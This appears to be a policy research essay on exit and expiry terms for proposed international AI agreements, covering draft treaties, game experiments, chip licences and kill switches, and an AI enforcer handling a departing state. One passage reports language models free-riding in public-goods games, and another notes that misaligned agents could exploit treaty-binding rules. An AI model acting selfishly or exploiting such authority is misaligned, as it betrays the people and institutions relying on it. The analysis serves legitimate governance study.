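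An AI enforcer could prevent this kind of free riding for any duty it controlled, but it might not control every duty. If locked chips enforced the limits on training while the leading states only promised to share AI's benefits, a heavy penalty on leavers would weaken the poorer members' threat to leave, which is their main means of holding the leaders to that promise. Spreading the losses from a withdrawal across all members, as the fur seal treaty of 1911 did, would preserve more of that threat.

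### Long commitments and known end dates

In Schneider and Weber's *Long-term commitment and cooperation*, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma chose how long to stay paired. Longer pairings led to more cooperation, but many players, especially uncooperative ones, avoided them. Long commitments also produced more cooperation when players chose them than when the experimenters imposed them. A state's willingness to accept a long term could therefore be evidence of its intentions. Its refusal would be harder to interpret, because a state that meant to comply might still refuse if it feared threats from outside the agreement.

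People seem more willing to bind those who come after them than themselves. Halali and Perez (2025), in *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability*, gave participants a way to make future generations continue cooperating, and found wide support for it despite the cost. Governments that sign a permanent agreement also bind their successors, so they may accept the agreement more easily than the people who will have to live under it.

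Experiments give mixed results on whether a known end date reduces cooperation. In Anderson's *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, players contributed similar amounts in early rounds whether they knew the last round or faced a known chance of continuing, but those who knew the last round contributed less in later rounds. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2011) ran a prisoner's dilemma in almost continuous time and found that people cooperated as much or more when they knew the end date, then switched sharply to defection just before it. With practice they defected later, whereas backward induction predicts that they would defect from the start.

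Both results suggest that an agreement with a sunset clause would be under the most strain near its end. The continuous game may be a fair model of an agreement with very fast monitoring, since players could respond to a defection almost at once. But these players lost very little from a last-minute defection, while a state might use the final weeks of an AI agreement to prepare for a decisive lead.

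### From students to states

Participants earned modest amounts, from about €11 in Dannenberg and colleagues' study to €24 in Kosfeld and colleagues' study. Small stakes probably exaggerate the role of fairness, because people lose little by rejecting an unequal deal. Players in the Kosfeld study rejected such deals less often when they stood to lose more by doing so. Small stakes also understate the temptation to leave, since no player could gain enough from one defection to dominate the others permanently.

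Commitments in these games lasted one round, so players could reconsider a bad one minutes later, and groups had many chances to learn. Governments deciding once whether to accept an AI enforcer would be more like players in the opening rounds, when binding organisations were less common. Experience with shorter or weaker agreements might help governments, as practice helped the students.

Most of the players also had the same endowments and payoffs, so a single rule could treat them all fairly. Dannenberg and colleagues suspect that differences in countries' wealth, costs and benefits would make it harder to agree on a common minimum. A country that leads in AI and one that trails it would disagree even about what counts as equal treatment, because the same cap on training would preserve the leader's advantage.

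The experiments are more useful for identifying motives than for predicting how many states would join. Participants, who had little at stake, showed fear of being left alone, dislike of outsiders who profit from others' restraint, and a wish to influence the rules. Governments may share these motives, but the experiments don't show how governments would weigh them against national survival.

### Language models as players

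Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of the same language model play 15 rounds of a game based on the 2006 experiment. Before each round, every copy chose a group with or without sanctions. Members of the group with sanctions could spend a token to add one token to another member's earnings or remove three. If all seven chose that group, each earned, before any sanctions, 52 tokens a round when everyone contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed.

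Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with sanctions more than 99% of the time and contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens, about as much as people had. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, chose that group only 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens. One of its explanations was that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Joining the group with sanctions did not guarantee cooperation. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, always joined it but contributed only 11.1 tokens.

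Human players gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments.

The apparent link between reasoning and selfishness in these tests may not hold for current systems. The tests took place in early 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. Two of the reasoning versions also played only one game each because of the expense.

These experiments tested models as players, which chose how to spend their own tokens and earned more or less as a result. An AI enforcer would instead apply rules that others had agreed, with no payoff of its own. A model that free-rides in a game might still apply a treaty accurately, and a generous player might fail to impose a required penalty. To test a model as an enforcer, researchers would have to give it disputed evidence, forged notices and pressure from a powerful member, and see whether it still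 followed the rules. The results for players would matter more directly if governments relied on AI agents to advise them on whether to join or leave.

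## What draft AI agreements say about withdrawal and expiry

Researchers who draft AI agreements have to write exit rules, and their drafts show what people who want limits on AI think those rules should be. No government has adopted any of these drafts, so they are weaker evidence than a signed treaty, whose terms rival governments had to accept.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Finke concentrates on how limits on AI should end. *An international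 treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a short treaty text that borrows from the NPT. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends provisions for a "conditional AI safety treaty". Of the texts compared here, governments have negotiated only the AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024), a European human rights organisation, opened for signature in September 2024.

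| Text | Duration | Reason the state must have | Notice | What a departing state must give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | Extraordinary events jeopardising its supreme interests | 12 months | Large groups of AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment |
| Finke | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | Extraordinary events | 4 months | Nothing specified |
| Miotti | No end date | Extraordinary events jeopardising its supreme interests | 6 months | Nothing |
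| Scholefield and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Council of Europe | No end date | None | 3 to 4 months | Nothing |

These texts leave enforcement to inspectors, regulators and governments rather than putting an AI system in charge, so a powerful state could still break its promises.

### Leaving the MIRI agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring.

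Article XV gives the agreement an unlimited duration and includes a supreme-interests clause similar to the NPT's. Unlike under the NPT, a departing state notifies only the technical body and does not have to describe the extraordinary events that prompted its withdrawal. The notice period is 12 months, compared with three months under the NPT.

During that year the state must help the others ensure that it cannot train or run dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must send its monitored chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. They think the agreement needs such barriers because if one country left to race towards superintelligence, others might follow.

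A state that has left can also still face what Article XII calls Protective Actions. If there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence, a member may act to stop it. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb them. It must use no more force than necessary and publicly state its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

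### How much this right to withdraw is worth

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes Article XV as a process for "orderly withdrawal". A state that completed the process would no longer have to accept inspections, allow interviews with its researchers, report its training runs or keep its promise not to retaliate against Protective Actions. But it would have no large groups of chips left; Scher and colleagues write that departing states "forgo the right to AI infrastructure". Its former partners would also still claim a right to attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

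Members, by contrast, could keep running existing AI models in monitored facilities. A departing state would be worse off in one respect than a state that had never joined. Outsiders would face export controls and possible Protective Actions, but they would not have to hand over chips they already owned. A government with many chips and doubts about the agreement would therefore have a reason not to join.

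The clause would not help a member that wanted to leave because an outsider was catching up, since the member would have to give up its chips just when it wanted to use them. The draft addresses that danger by stopping the outsider. Withdrawal would be more useful to a state that felt threatened by membership itself, for instance because inspectors were passing on its military secrets. That state would benefit from leaving, but it would also lose a great deal. Article XV therefore gives members a right to leave the institution but little chance of escaping its limits on AI.

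However, these limits might do little to constrain the United States or China in practice. Nobody could force either country to hand over its chips without risking a war. Since the Executive Council decides by consensus, each could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the MIRI draft in effect lets both countries veto punishment, but it also lets any member use force without waiting for a vote.

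Article XV leaves unclear whether a withdrawal takes effect if the 12 months run out and the state still has its chips. The designers of an AI enforcer would have to choose between releasing the state when the 12 months end and releasing it only after inspectors had certified that it had surrendered the chips.

The legal basis for attacking a former member is also doubtful. A treaty generally cannot take away the rights of a state that is not a party to it, so the draft relies on the right of self-defence under the UN Charter. Many governments would not accept that this right covers an attack on a data centre that might one day produce a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the NPT. Those sanctions are a weak precedent for letting one state bomb another on its own judgement, because the Council was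 using its own powers under the Charter.

One critic has called the withdrawal terms "undercooked" and asked why a superpower would give a new body power it could never take back, when the Soviet Union had refused something similar after the Second World War. One of the drafters replied that the agreement assumes leaders who are already very worried about superintelligence. The drafter argued that neither refusing to sign nor withdrawing would be very attractive, because members would keep AI chips away from outsiders. A state that joined would have chips to run existing models, while one that stayed out would either have none or risk disruption of its AI work. The drafter admitted having little confidence in the details of the withdrawal terms.

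This reply is persuasive for countries that import their chips, but less so for the United States, which has little to fear from being cut off because its companies design most of those chips. The assumption that leaders are worried also weakens over time. A government frightened enough to sign would not want to leave, so the exit terms matter most when a later government is less afraid and might not have signed the agreement itself.

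### Who could relax the MIRI limits

Although the agreement has no end date, Scher and colleagues intend it to last only until AI development stops being catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several possible tests for this. Researchers might need a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), and experts might need to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also need strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Political leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

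Article XV contains no such test, so members would have to relax the limits through the agreement's ordinary procedure for changes. The technical body could adjust the thresholds, subject to a veto by the Executive Council, and larger changes would require the Council to adopt an amendment by consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the restrictions in place, even if every other member thought the danger had passed.

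The other members would have even less influence. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect for everyone once the Council's members agreed on it. The study of 264 organisations' charters found that states tend to want an exit clause when they expect others to outvote them. Under this draft, they could withdraw, but they would lose their AI industry if they did.

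### Tests for ending the limits

Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with a specific test for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most of the treaties' exit terms deal with a state that wants to leave early. An AI agreement would also need conditions for relaxing its limits, because its members would hope to resume development eventually. Finke assumes the agreement would cap the computing power used in training, so meeting those conditions would raise the cap, probably in several steps.

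Finke proposes four criteria for judging such a condition, in descending order of importance:

- **Accuracy:** whether it reflects the real level of danger, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether a member keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- **Verifiability:** whether all the members can tell when AI developers or governments have met it.
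- **Precedent:** whether something similar has worked in earlier treaties.

This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they also expect large economic benefits from it. Less frightened governments would probably give sovereignty more weight. Finke then grades seven approaches:

| Approach | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
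|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A test that members agree on later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

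The grades are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. An absence of incidents gets a medium grade for accuracy, but Finke concedes that safe use of today's restricted systems may be weak evidence that more powerful ones would be safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents on purpose. A global AI project would be easy to verify, but if the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing.

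Only preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, gets a high grade for accuracy, but it is hard to measure. Members could appoint a council of experts to estimate, for example, the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But a government that cared more about unemployment than the council did, or was more cautious, would resent being overruled.

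Narrower technical tests would be easier to apply but could give false reassurance. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If an AI enforcer had been set to lift limits once a system passed the first trial, it might have relied on a safeguard that was about to fail. Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring a delay after a system passes so that outsiders can try to break it.

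### A five-year agreement with four months' notice

Finke recommends imposing the limits at once but setting the conditions for relaxing them later, because nobody yet knows how to define sufficient preparedness. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which states mainly promised to do research, and which led to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke wants limits from the start because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

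The agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

A government that wants to race can therefore reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and be free of the limits after five years. New START lapsed in a similar way, because both sides had to act to keep its limits. Finke suggests that approval by only some members might be enough, which would prevent a small state from blocking the conditions. That would not help if the United States or China held out, since the agreement depends on both. If the limits instead continued by default, a member that liked them could block any relaxation, as in the MIRI draft.

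Finke bases the notice period on one scenario, in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of this kind so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be out of the agreement by the time the outsider could start training. This works only if the member notices the construction immediately and already has enough computing power. Finke adds that faster construction or better monitoring of outsiders would change the calculation.

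Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if nobody outside the agreement could plausibly develop frontier AI. Finke cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The naval treaty is weak support for this, because Japan ended it as soon as its minimum term allowed. It better supports barring withdrawal for a set period and allowing it afterward. Finke's five-year term would have much the same effect, and governments might accept five years without a right to withdraw more readily than an unlimited commitment.

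A member might want to leave because of an outsider, but also because a rival cheats or because the agreement damages its economy much more than the other members'. The general law of treaties would still let members respond to a material breach, but it would give little help to a state that had simply made a bad bargain.

### Why the two proposals differ

Scher and colleagues make withdrawal slow and difficult because they worry most about a member leaving to build superintelligence. Finke makes it quick to keep members from being trapped in the agreement while an outsider overtakes them.

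The treatment of chips matters more than the eight-month difference in notice, because it largely determines how soon a departing state could start a forbidden training run. Under Finke's draft, the state would keep its data centres and could start a run the day its withdrawal took effect, so the others would have little more than four months to prepare. Under the MIRI draft, it would have to rebuild its AI industry first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if existing chips and the industry that makes them were gone, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. A single state that had surrendered its equipment could face a similar delay if nobody sold it new chips.

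The proposals also assume different kinds of enforcement. Finke deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that members cannot shut down each other's AI systems and comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government that felt trapped would then probably break the agreement, so the other members lose less by allowing an easy exit than it seems. If an AI enforcer could prevent violations, they would give up much more control by allowing the same exit. Scher and colleagues mention stronger deterrents, such as kill switches and chip licences, but leave them out of their draft.

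Neither proposal deals well with both dangers. A member threatened by an outsider needs to act within months, while its partners need to know that it is not using the outsider as an excuse to leave. Finke leaves open what should happen if the other members consider a withdrawal illegitimate, and the MIRI draft would disarm a withdrawing state just as thoroughly whether its reason for leaving was good or bad.

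### Exit terms in the other texts

Miotti's draft treaty follows the NPT more closely. A departing state must send the UN Secretary-General a statement of the extraordinary events that led it to withdraw, and the withdrawal takes effect six months later. The state keeps all its chips, and the treaty has no special rules for former members. A government could therefore use the six months to plan a large training run and begin it the day its withdrawal takes effect.

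Under Miotti's treaty, an international agency may lift the cap on training if it obtains "compelling evidence" that it can safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. But members only promise to negotiate the creation of that agency, so at first nobody would have the authority to apply the test. A separate article bans human-level AI and superintelligence outright, with no provision for lifting the ban, so members still couldn't build them even if the agency found them safe and removed the cap.

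Scholefield and colleagues include no terms on duration or withdrawal, perhaps because they list recommendations rather than treaty articles. They propose that government AI safety institutes examine any model above a certain size during its development, and that states be required to pause work on any model the institutes consider too dangerous. Work could presumably resume once the institutes were satisfied. Limits that apply to one model at a time need an end date less, because a safe model can go ahead while the treaty stays in force. But if negotiators turned the list into a treaty without an exit clause, the Vienna Convention's default rule would apply, and members might have no right to leave.

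The Council of Europe's convention, which requires parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy, is the easiest to leave. Under Article 35, a party may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month that follows three months' notice, so a notice received on 10 January would take effect on 1 May.

Governments kept an easy way out of the one AI treaty they have negotiated, but they had little reason to argue over the withdrawal terms. The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts most research on AI systems that are not yet available for use. A state would gain almost no military advantage by leaving, so the others did not need a long notice period or any control over its equipment.

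Even this convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states.

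### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, whose participation matters most, have not begun to negotiate limits that would need exit terms. Their Super Intelligence Dialogue, set up in September 2026, is only a forum for exchanging views. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to Udinmwen, Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies when Trump and Xi reached their November understanding on military AI. The announcements set no duration or notice period, and either government could abandon these arrangements at any time.

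The new channel for AI incidents resembles an early step in the path that Scher and colleagues sketch towards their agreement. In their second stage, American and Chinese officials set up secure communications and notify each other before major training runs. In the third, the two countries negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. A formal agreement takes effect only in the fourth. Negotiators who followed this path would have some experience of each other's monitoring before they settled the terms of withdrawal.

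## How an AI enforcer could treat a state that is leaving

An exit clause states when a departing member is no longer legally bound. An AI enforcer also needs instructions for handling that member's chips, software or weapons before and after that date, which few proposals include.

### Changing the treaty that AI agents obey

If a government's AI agents refuse orders that would breach a treaty, then when the government withdraws, someone has to change which text the agents follow. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves open how that should happen.

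The value of the commitment depends on who can make that change. If the departing government can do it alone, it can leave easily, but it can also cheat by swapping the text without giving notice. The article suggests that agents could connect regularly to a certified server that audits their legal reasoning, and that developers could lock certified models against changes. If the other members controlled the lock, a departing state would need their help before its own agents would fully obey it again.

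This could make a leading AI state's promise to share the technology's benefits "nearly irrevocable". Poorer countries would need protection mainly against the leader's withdrawal, so an easy exit would defeat the purpose.

A government could get around the lock by building new agents that had never followed the treaty. This might be slow if its existing agents did most of its programming and refused to help. The article considers requiring treaty-following models to ensure that their successors follow the treaty too. It warns that most states might refuse to give AI systems so much authority, and that misaligned agents could exploit it. A state that had accepted such a rule might need human programmers or foreign models to build replacements for its agents.

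Domestic law could cause another delay. In some countries a treaty has no domestic effect until the legislature passes a statute, and the article asks whether agents there should follow the treaty or the statute. Agents that followed the statute would stay bound after withdrawal until the legislature repealed the statute. A parliament that opposed the withdrawal could therefore keep the government's agents bound by the terms of a treaty the country had left.

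Agents might also disagree about whether a withdrawal was valid. The article expects states to want agents that favour their own side when several readings of a treaty are defensible. The departing state's agents could then conclude that the treaty no longer bound them, while the other members' agents still treated the state as bound. To settle such disagreements, the article proposes a tribunal whose rulings would guide all the agents and which could decide hypothetical cases in advance. Members could ask it to rule on imagined withdrawals, such as one announced after a coup, before any government had a stake in the answer.

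### Chip licences, kill switches and equipment abroad

Scher and colleagues mention three optional hardware barriers to withdrawal: chip licences, mutual kill switches and data centres in third countries.

A chip licence is a cryptographic key that works like a temporary password. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that the key unlocks a set amount of computation. Once that amount is used up, the chip shuts down or slows down until its operator obtains a new key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body issue such licences, limited by time or by computation, and calls the result a "controllable pause button" that works even on chips already in use.

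Aarne and Petrie distinguish fixed rules, which bind all users equally, from discretionary controls, which let someone restrict particular devices or turn them off. If a state leaves and the other members do nothing, any of its chips with fixed rules keep running under the old limits, while any that need licences stop. A state that relies on licensed chips may be legally free to train any model it likes, but it can't train one unless the others issue a permanent licence.

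A control this powerful could be abused. Aarne and Petrie consider having two rival blocs make security parts for each other's chips. They advise against this for the processor that enforces the rules, because one bloc could hide flaws in the licence mechanism and use them to restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. A state that had just announced its withdrawal would be an obvious target. It would also have a strong motive to forge licences, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* identifies as a risk.

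Mutual kill switches would let the United States and China each permanently shut off the other's large groups of AI chips. This might deter both from leaving, but a notice of withdrawal could start a crisis, because each side would have reason to use its switch before the other did. Neither would want to give up its switch first. Licences would make such a crisis less dangerous, because the members can renew a lapsed licence but can't repair a destroyed chip.

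Placing data centres in a third country lets the host confiscate or destroy them if their owner leaves. The owner then depends on the host to keep the machines running or ship them home. A host outside the agreement would owe the members nothing under it, so they would need a separate contract with the host. If the host were a member and left, it could still be holding the others' equipment.

None of these barriers applies to unlocked chips that a state makes for itself, so they would constrain countries that import their chips more than countries that could make their own.

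### Leaving a jointly built enforcer

The essay *Freeing Thucydides* imagines states handing their weapons to a jointly built AI. A state that later withdrew might have no forces to take back, because the AI could have scrapped the weapons years earlier and the factories that made them might have closed. If the AI simply stopped treating the state as a member, the state would lose the AI's protection as soon as it left.

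The AI could instead give the state a share of the common arsenal. Handing over the weapons gradually would leave the state weak for months beside neighbours that the AI still protected, but doing so all at once would leave those neighbours facing an armed country outside the rules. The AI could keep defending the departing state until it had rebuilt its forces, but the remaining members would then be protecting a country that might be arming against them.

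Members could avoid some of this by each keeping a reserve of weapons from the start. But a reserve large enough to make leaving safe might also let a state resist the enforcer while it was still a member. Members would have to settle the terms of leaving before handing over their weapons, because afterwards a departing state would have no way to insist on better ones.

### Three policies for one departing state

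Suppose a country called Norvia belongs to a ten-member agreement that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It owns 200,000 AI chips, 50,000 of them in a data centre in another member state. Every 30 days, each chip needs a new licence signed by seven members. Norvia may withdraw on 12 months' notice. If it left with its chips, it could train a dangerous model in four months, but without them it would need three years. The other members would need ten months to prepare.

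They could program the enforcer to release Norvia freely, to release it only after disarming it, or to treat its exit as a breach.

| Stage | Free release | Release after disarmament | Exit as breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Start the 12 months | Start the 12 months and check the list of chips | Start penalties |
| Standstill | Keep limits and licences in force | Keep limits in force while inspectors remove equipment | Stop renewing licences |
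| Unwinding of shared assets | Unlock Norvia's chips and return those held abroad | Release Norvia once its chips are gone | Seize or disable the chips |
| Life as a non-party | No restrictions | No restrictions, but no large stock of chips | Restrictions continue |

The choice depends largely on what the members fear. If they fear falling behind Norvia, free release is fairly safe. The enforcer blocks forbidden training until the last day of notice, so the members have 16 months' warning and need only ten. Even if Norvia's preparations cut its breakout time to one month, the members would still have 13 months' warning.

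If the other members fear the technology itself, being ready to race does not protect them. MIRI argues that a single deployment of misaligned superintelligence would be worse than nuclear war. It considers departing members an unusually large risk because it expects the coalition to include the countries with most of the world's AI hardware. Members who agreed with MIRI would not want the enforcer to release Norvia while Norvia still had the means to build such a system.

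### Notice

Under free release, the enforcer confirms that the notice is genuine, records the date and informs the other members. Norvia loses nothing by announcing its plans, so it has little reason to hide them. But for the same reason, it can easily use a notice as a bargaining threat, and nervous partners may respond by giving notice themselves.

Disarmament requires an accurate list of Norvia's chips. Inspectors who began the list on the day Norvia gave notice would be too late, because a government planning to leave could hide chips beforehand. Aarne and Petrie suggest measures that could run throughout a state's membership, including a chip registry, random inspections, rough location checks and logs of when each chip was on. The nine states that stayed would have to accept the same intrusion, in case one of them left.

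If the enforcer treats exit as a breach, it penalizes a state as soon as the state gives notice. This discourages members from threatening to leave to win concessions, and it might stop a chain of departures before it begins. But a treaty can't sensibly grant a right to withdraw and then punish its use, so the policy fits only an agreement that allows no exit. Under such an agreement, an attempt to withdraw could amount to repudiation, which is a material breach under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. But the Convention's remedy is to let the innocent parties suspend or end the treaty, which would not keep Norvia within the treaty's limits.

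Penalizing a state for giving notice would also deprive the other members of their warning, because a government that expected penalties would try to defeat the locks before it announced anything. Penalties make more sense against a state that has already cheated, but the enforcer can punish cheating whether or not the state leaves.

A forged withdrawal notice would do little harm if states could leave freely, but it could cripple a country if it triggered penalties. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a state accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to provide clarification. An enforcer could similarly wait for Norvia to confirm its notice before doing anything irreversible.

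### Standstill

Norvia remains a member during its notice year, so it is still bound by all the limits and entitled to the benefits of membership. Under free release, the enforcer has to keep Norvia's chips running. But under the licence rule, any four of the other nine members could stop the chips by refusing to sign. To prevent this, the treaty could make licence renewal automatic during the notice year unless seven members voted against it.

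The other members might worry more about what Norvia could learn in that year, because it would keep seeing shared research and could use it against them after leaving. The enforcer could end Norvia's access to new research on the day it gives notice, without touching the chips. Cutting off the monitoring data would be harder to justify, because Norvia would still be bound by the agreement and would need to know that its partners were complying.

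Under the disarmament policy, the equipment is removed during this year, and inspectors need more access than usual. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision to inspect it, but the Council can order only 20 such inspections a year in each country unless it changes the limit. The Council might need to raise the limit for a departing state with chips at many sites. Norvia could reasonably object that foreign inspectors would learn the most about its facilities just as it lost its partners' protection.

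Treating exit as a breach means refusing to renew the licences. If the renewal dates were spread evenly, half of Norvia's chips would stop within 15 days and all of them within 30. This would prevent any last-minute training run. It would also shut down any hospitals, banks and offices that relied on the same chips, and give Norvia an urgent reason to break the locks.

A small computing allowance for essential services could also be used for forbidden training, because a limit on the amount of computation can't separate the two. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, all 200,000 together would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three and a half hours. Even 1% of their monthly capacity would be enough for two forbidden training runs.

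The enforcer would therefore have to check what the chips were doing. Alternatively, Norvia could exchange them for chips that run existing models efficiently but train new ones badly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that engineers could probably adapt today's specialised chips for training, so manufacturers would have to design new ones that are harder to adapt.

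### Unwinding shared assets

By the end of the notice year, the members must decide who keeps the equipment that Norvia acquired or used under the agreement. Governments debated a similar question under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) after North Korea announced its exit in 2003.

Around the time of the treaty's 2005 review conference, France, Germany and then the European Union proposed that a departing state should remain answerable for earlier violations. They also wanted nuclear goods it had acquired for peaceful purposes to stay under inspection, be returned to the supplier or be dismantled. Other members, including Iran and Egypt, resisted new conditions on the right to withdraw, which they saw as an attempt to rewrite Article X without amending the treaty. The 2005 conference reached no substantive agreement. The final document of the 2010 conference attributed the ideas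 to many members but did not adopt them as rules.

In Resolution 1887, passed unanimously in September 2009, the UN Security Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It encouraged countries that export nuclear goods to reserve the right to demand them back if the buyer ended its inspection agreement, and urged them to require that inspections of those goods continue in that case.

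The statement on liability added little to existing law, since Article 70 of the Vienna Convention already preserves responsibility for past breaches. The passages on nuclear goods relied on exporters to put return conditions in their contracts, and did not themselves oblige a departing state to return anything. Such contracts cover only what a state has imported, so they would not cover the plutonium North Korea made in a reactor it had built itself.

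Chip exporters could include similar terms, and an AI enforcer could apply them by locking any chip that the buyer failed to return. Those contracts would not cover Norvia's own chips or any models it had trained, and it could copy the models before inspectors arrived.

To release Norvia freely, the members would issue permanent licences for all 200,000 chips, and the host would send back the 50,000 on its territory. The remaining members would also have to cancel Norvia's power to sign their licences. States would probably invest more in shared facilities if they knew they could recover their property. But the members could not revoke the permanent licences if they learned a week later that Norvia had lied about its reasons for leaving.

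Disarming Norvia would cost it chips worth about $6 billion at 2025 prices. The other members could compensate it, as Scher and colleagues suggest governments do for owners who hand in chips at the start of an agreement. This would lower the cost of leaving without letting Norvia keep the capability its partners fear. It would not help much if Norvia was leaving because an outsider was about to overtake it.

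It is also difficult to decide who should act first. If Norvia gave up its chips first, the others could refuse to release it, but if they released it first, it could keep the chips. An AI enforcer could reduce this problem by lifting the restrictions on each site as soon as it confirmed that the chips there were gone. Norvia would then risk only one site's chips at a time.

If the members treated exit as a breach, they could seize or disable the chips before Norvia gained any lead. But the 50,000 chips abroad are worth about $1.5 billion, so members that could keep them might profit from driving Norvia out. Requiring the host to store or destroy the chips would remove that temptation.

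International law favours storing the chips. Under rules drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, countermeasures against a breach may not involve force and should, as far as possible, allow the suspended obligations to resume later. Refusing to renew a licence fits those rules better than burning out a chip, although Norvia's earlier consent to a kill switch might separately justify burning it out.

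### Life as a non-party

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. Once Norvia's withdrawal takes effect, the remaining members therefore can't impose new duties on it by amending the treaty or by voting to keep its chips locked. A survival clause could still bind Norvia, because it accepted the clause while it was a member. But if the clause preserved every important restriction, the right to withdraw would have little effect.

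The members would still have some lawful ways to act against Norvia:

- They could hold it responsible for violations it committed before leaving.
- They could refuse to trade with it in AI chips and services, unless another treaty required them to.
- They could ask the Security Council for sanctions or military action, which any permanent member could veto.
- They could claim a right of self-defence, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, but a training run is hard to treat as an actual or imminent armed attack.

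Trade restrictions need the least legal justification. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, members would deny outsiders advanced chips and the machines that make them, ban imports of their AI services, and forbid members' citizens to help with prohibited research abroad. An outsider's existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. If the members had disarmed Norvia, they would depend on this embargo to keep it disarmed, and a single willing supplier could undo the embargo.

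If the other members had released Norvia freely, they would have to coexist with a country that has 200,000 unlocked chips. This might be tolerable if, as Aarne and Petrie expect, the actors with the most computing power keep the most capable AI, which they could use to defend themselves against weaker rivals. Their argument is less reassuring if the departing state is the United States or China, or if one reckless project could endanger everyone.

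Keeping Norvia's chips locked indefinitely as punishment would be the hardest policy to defend. The agreement would no longer oblige Norvia to observe the limits that the locks enforced, and Norvia would have nothing to gain by behaving well. The members could give it a reason to cooperate by promising to restore its licences if it rejoined.

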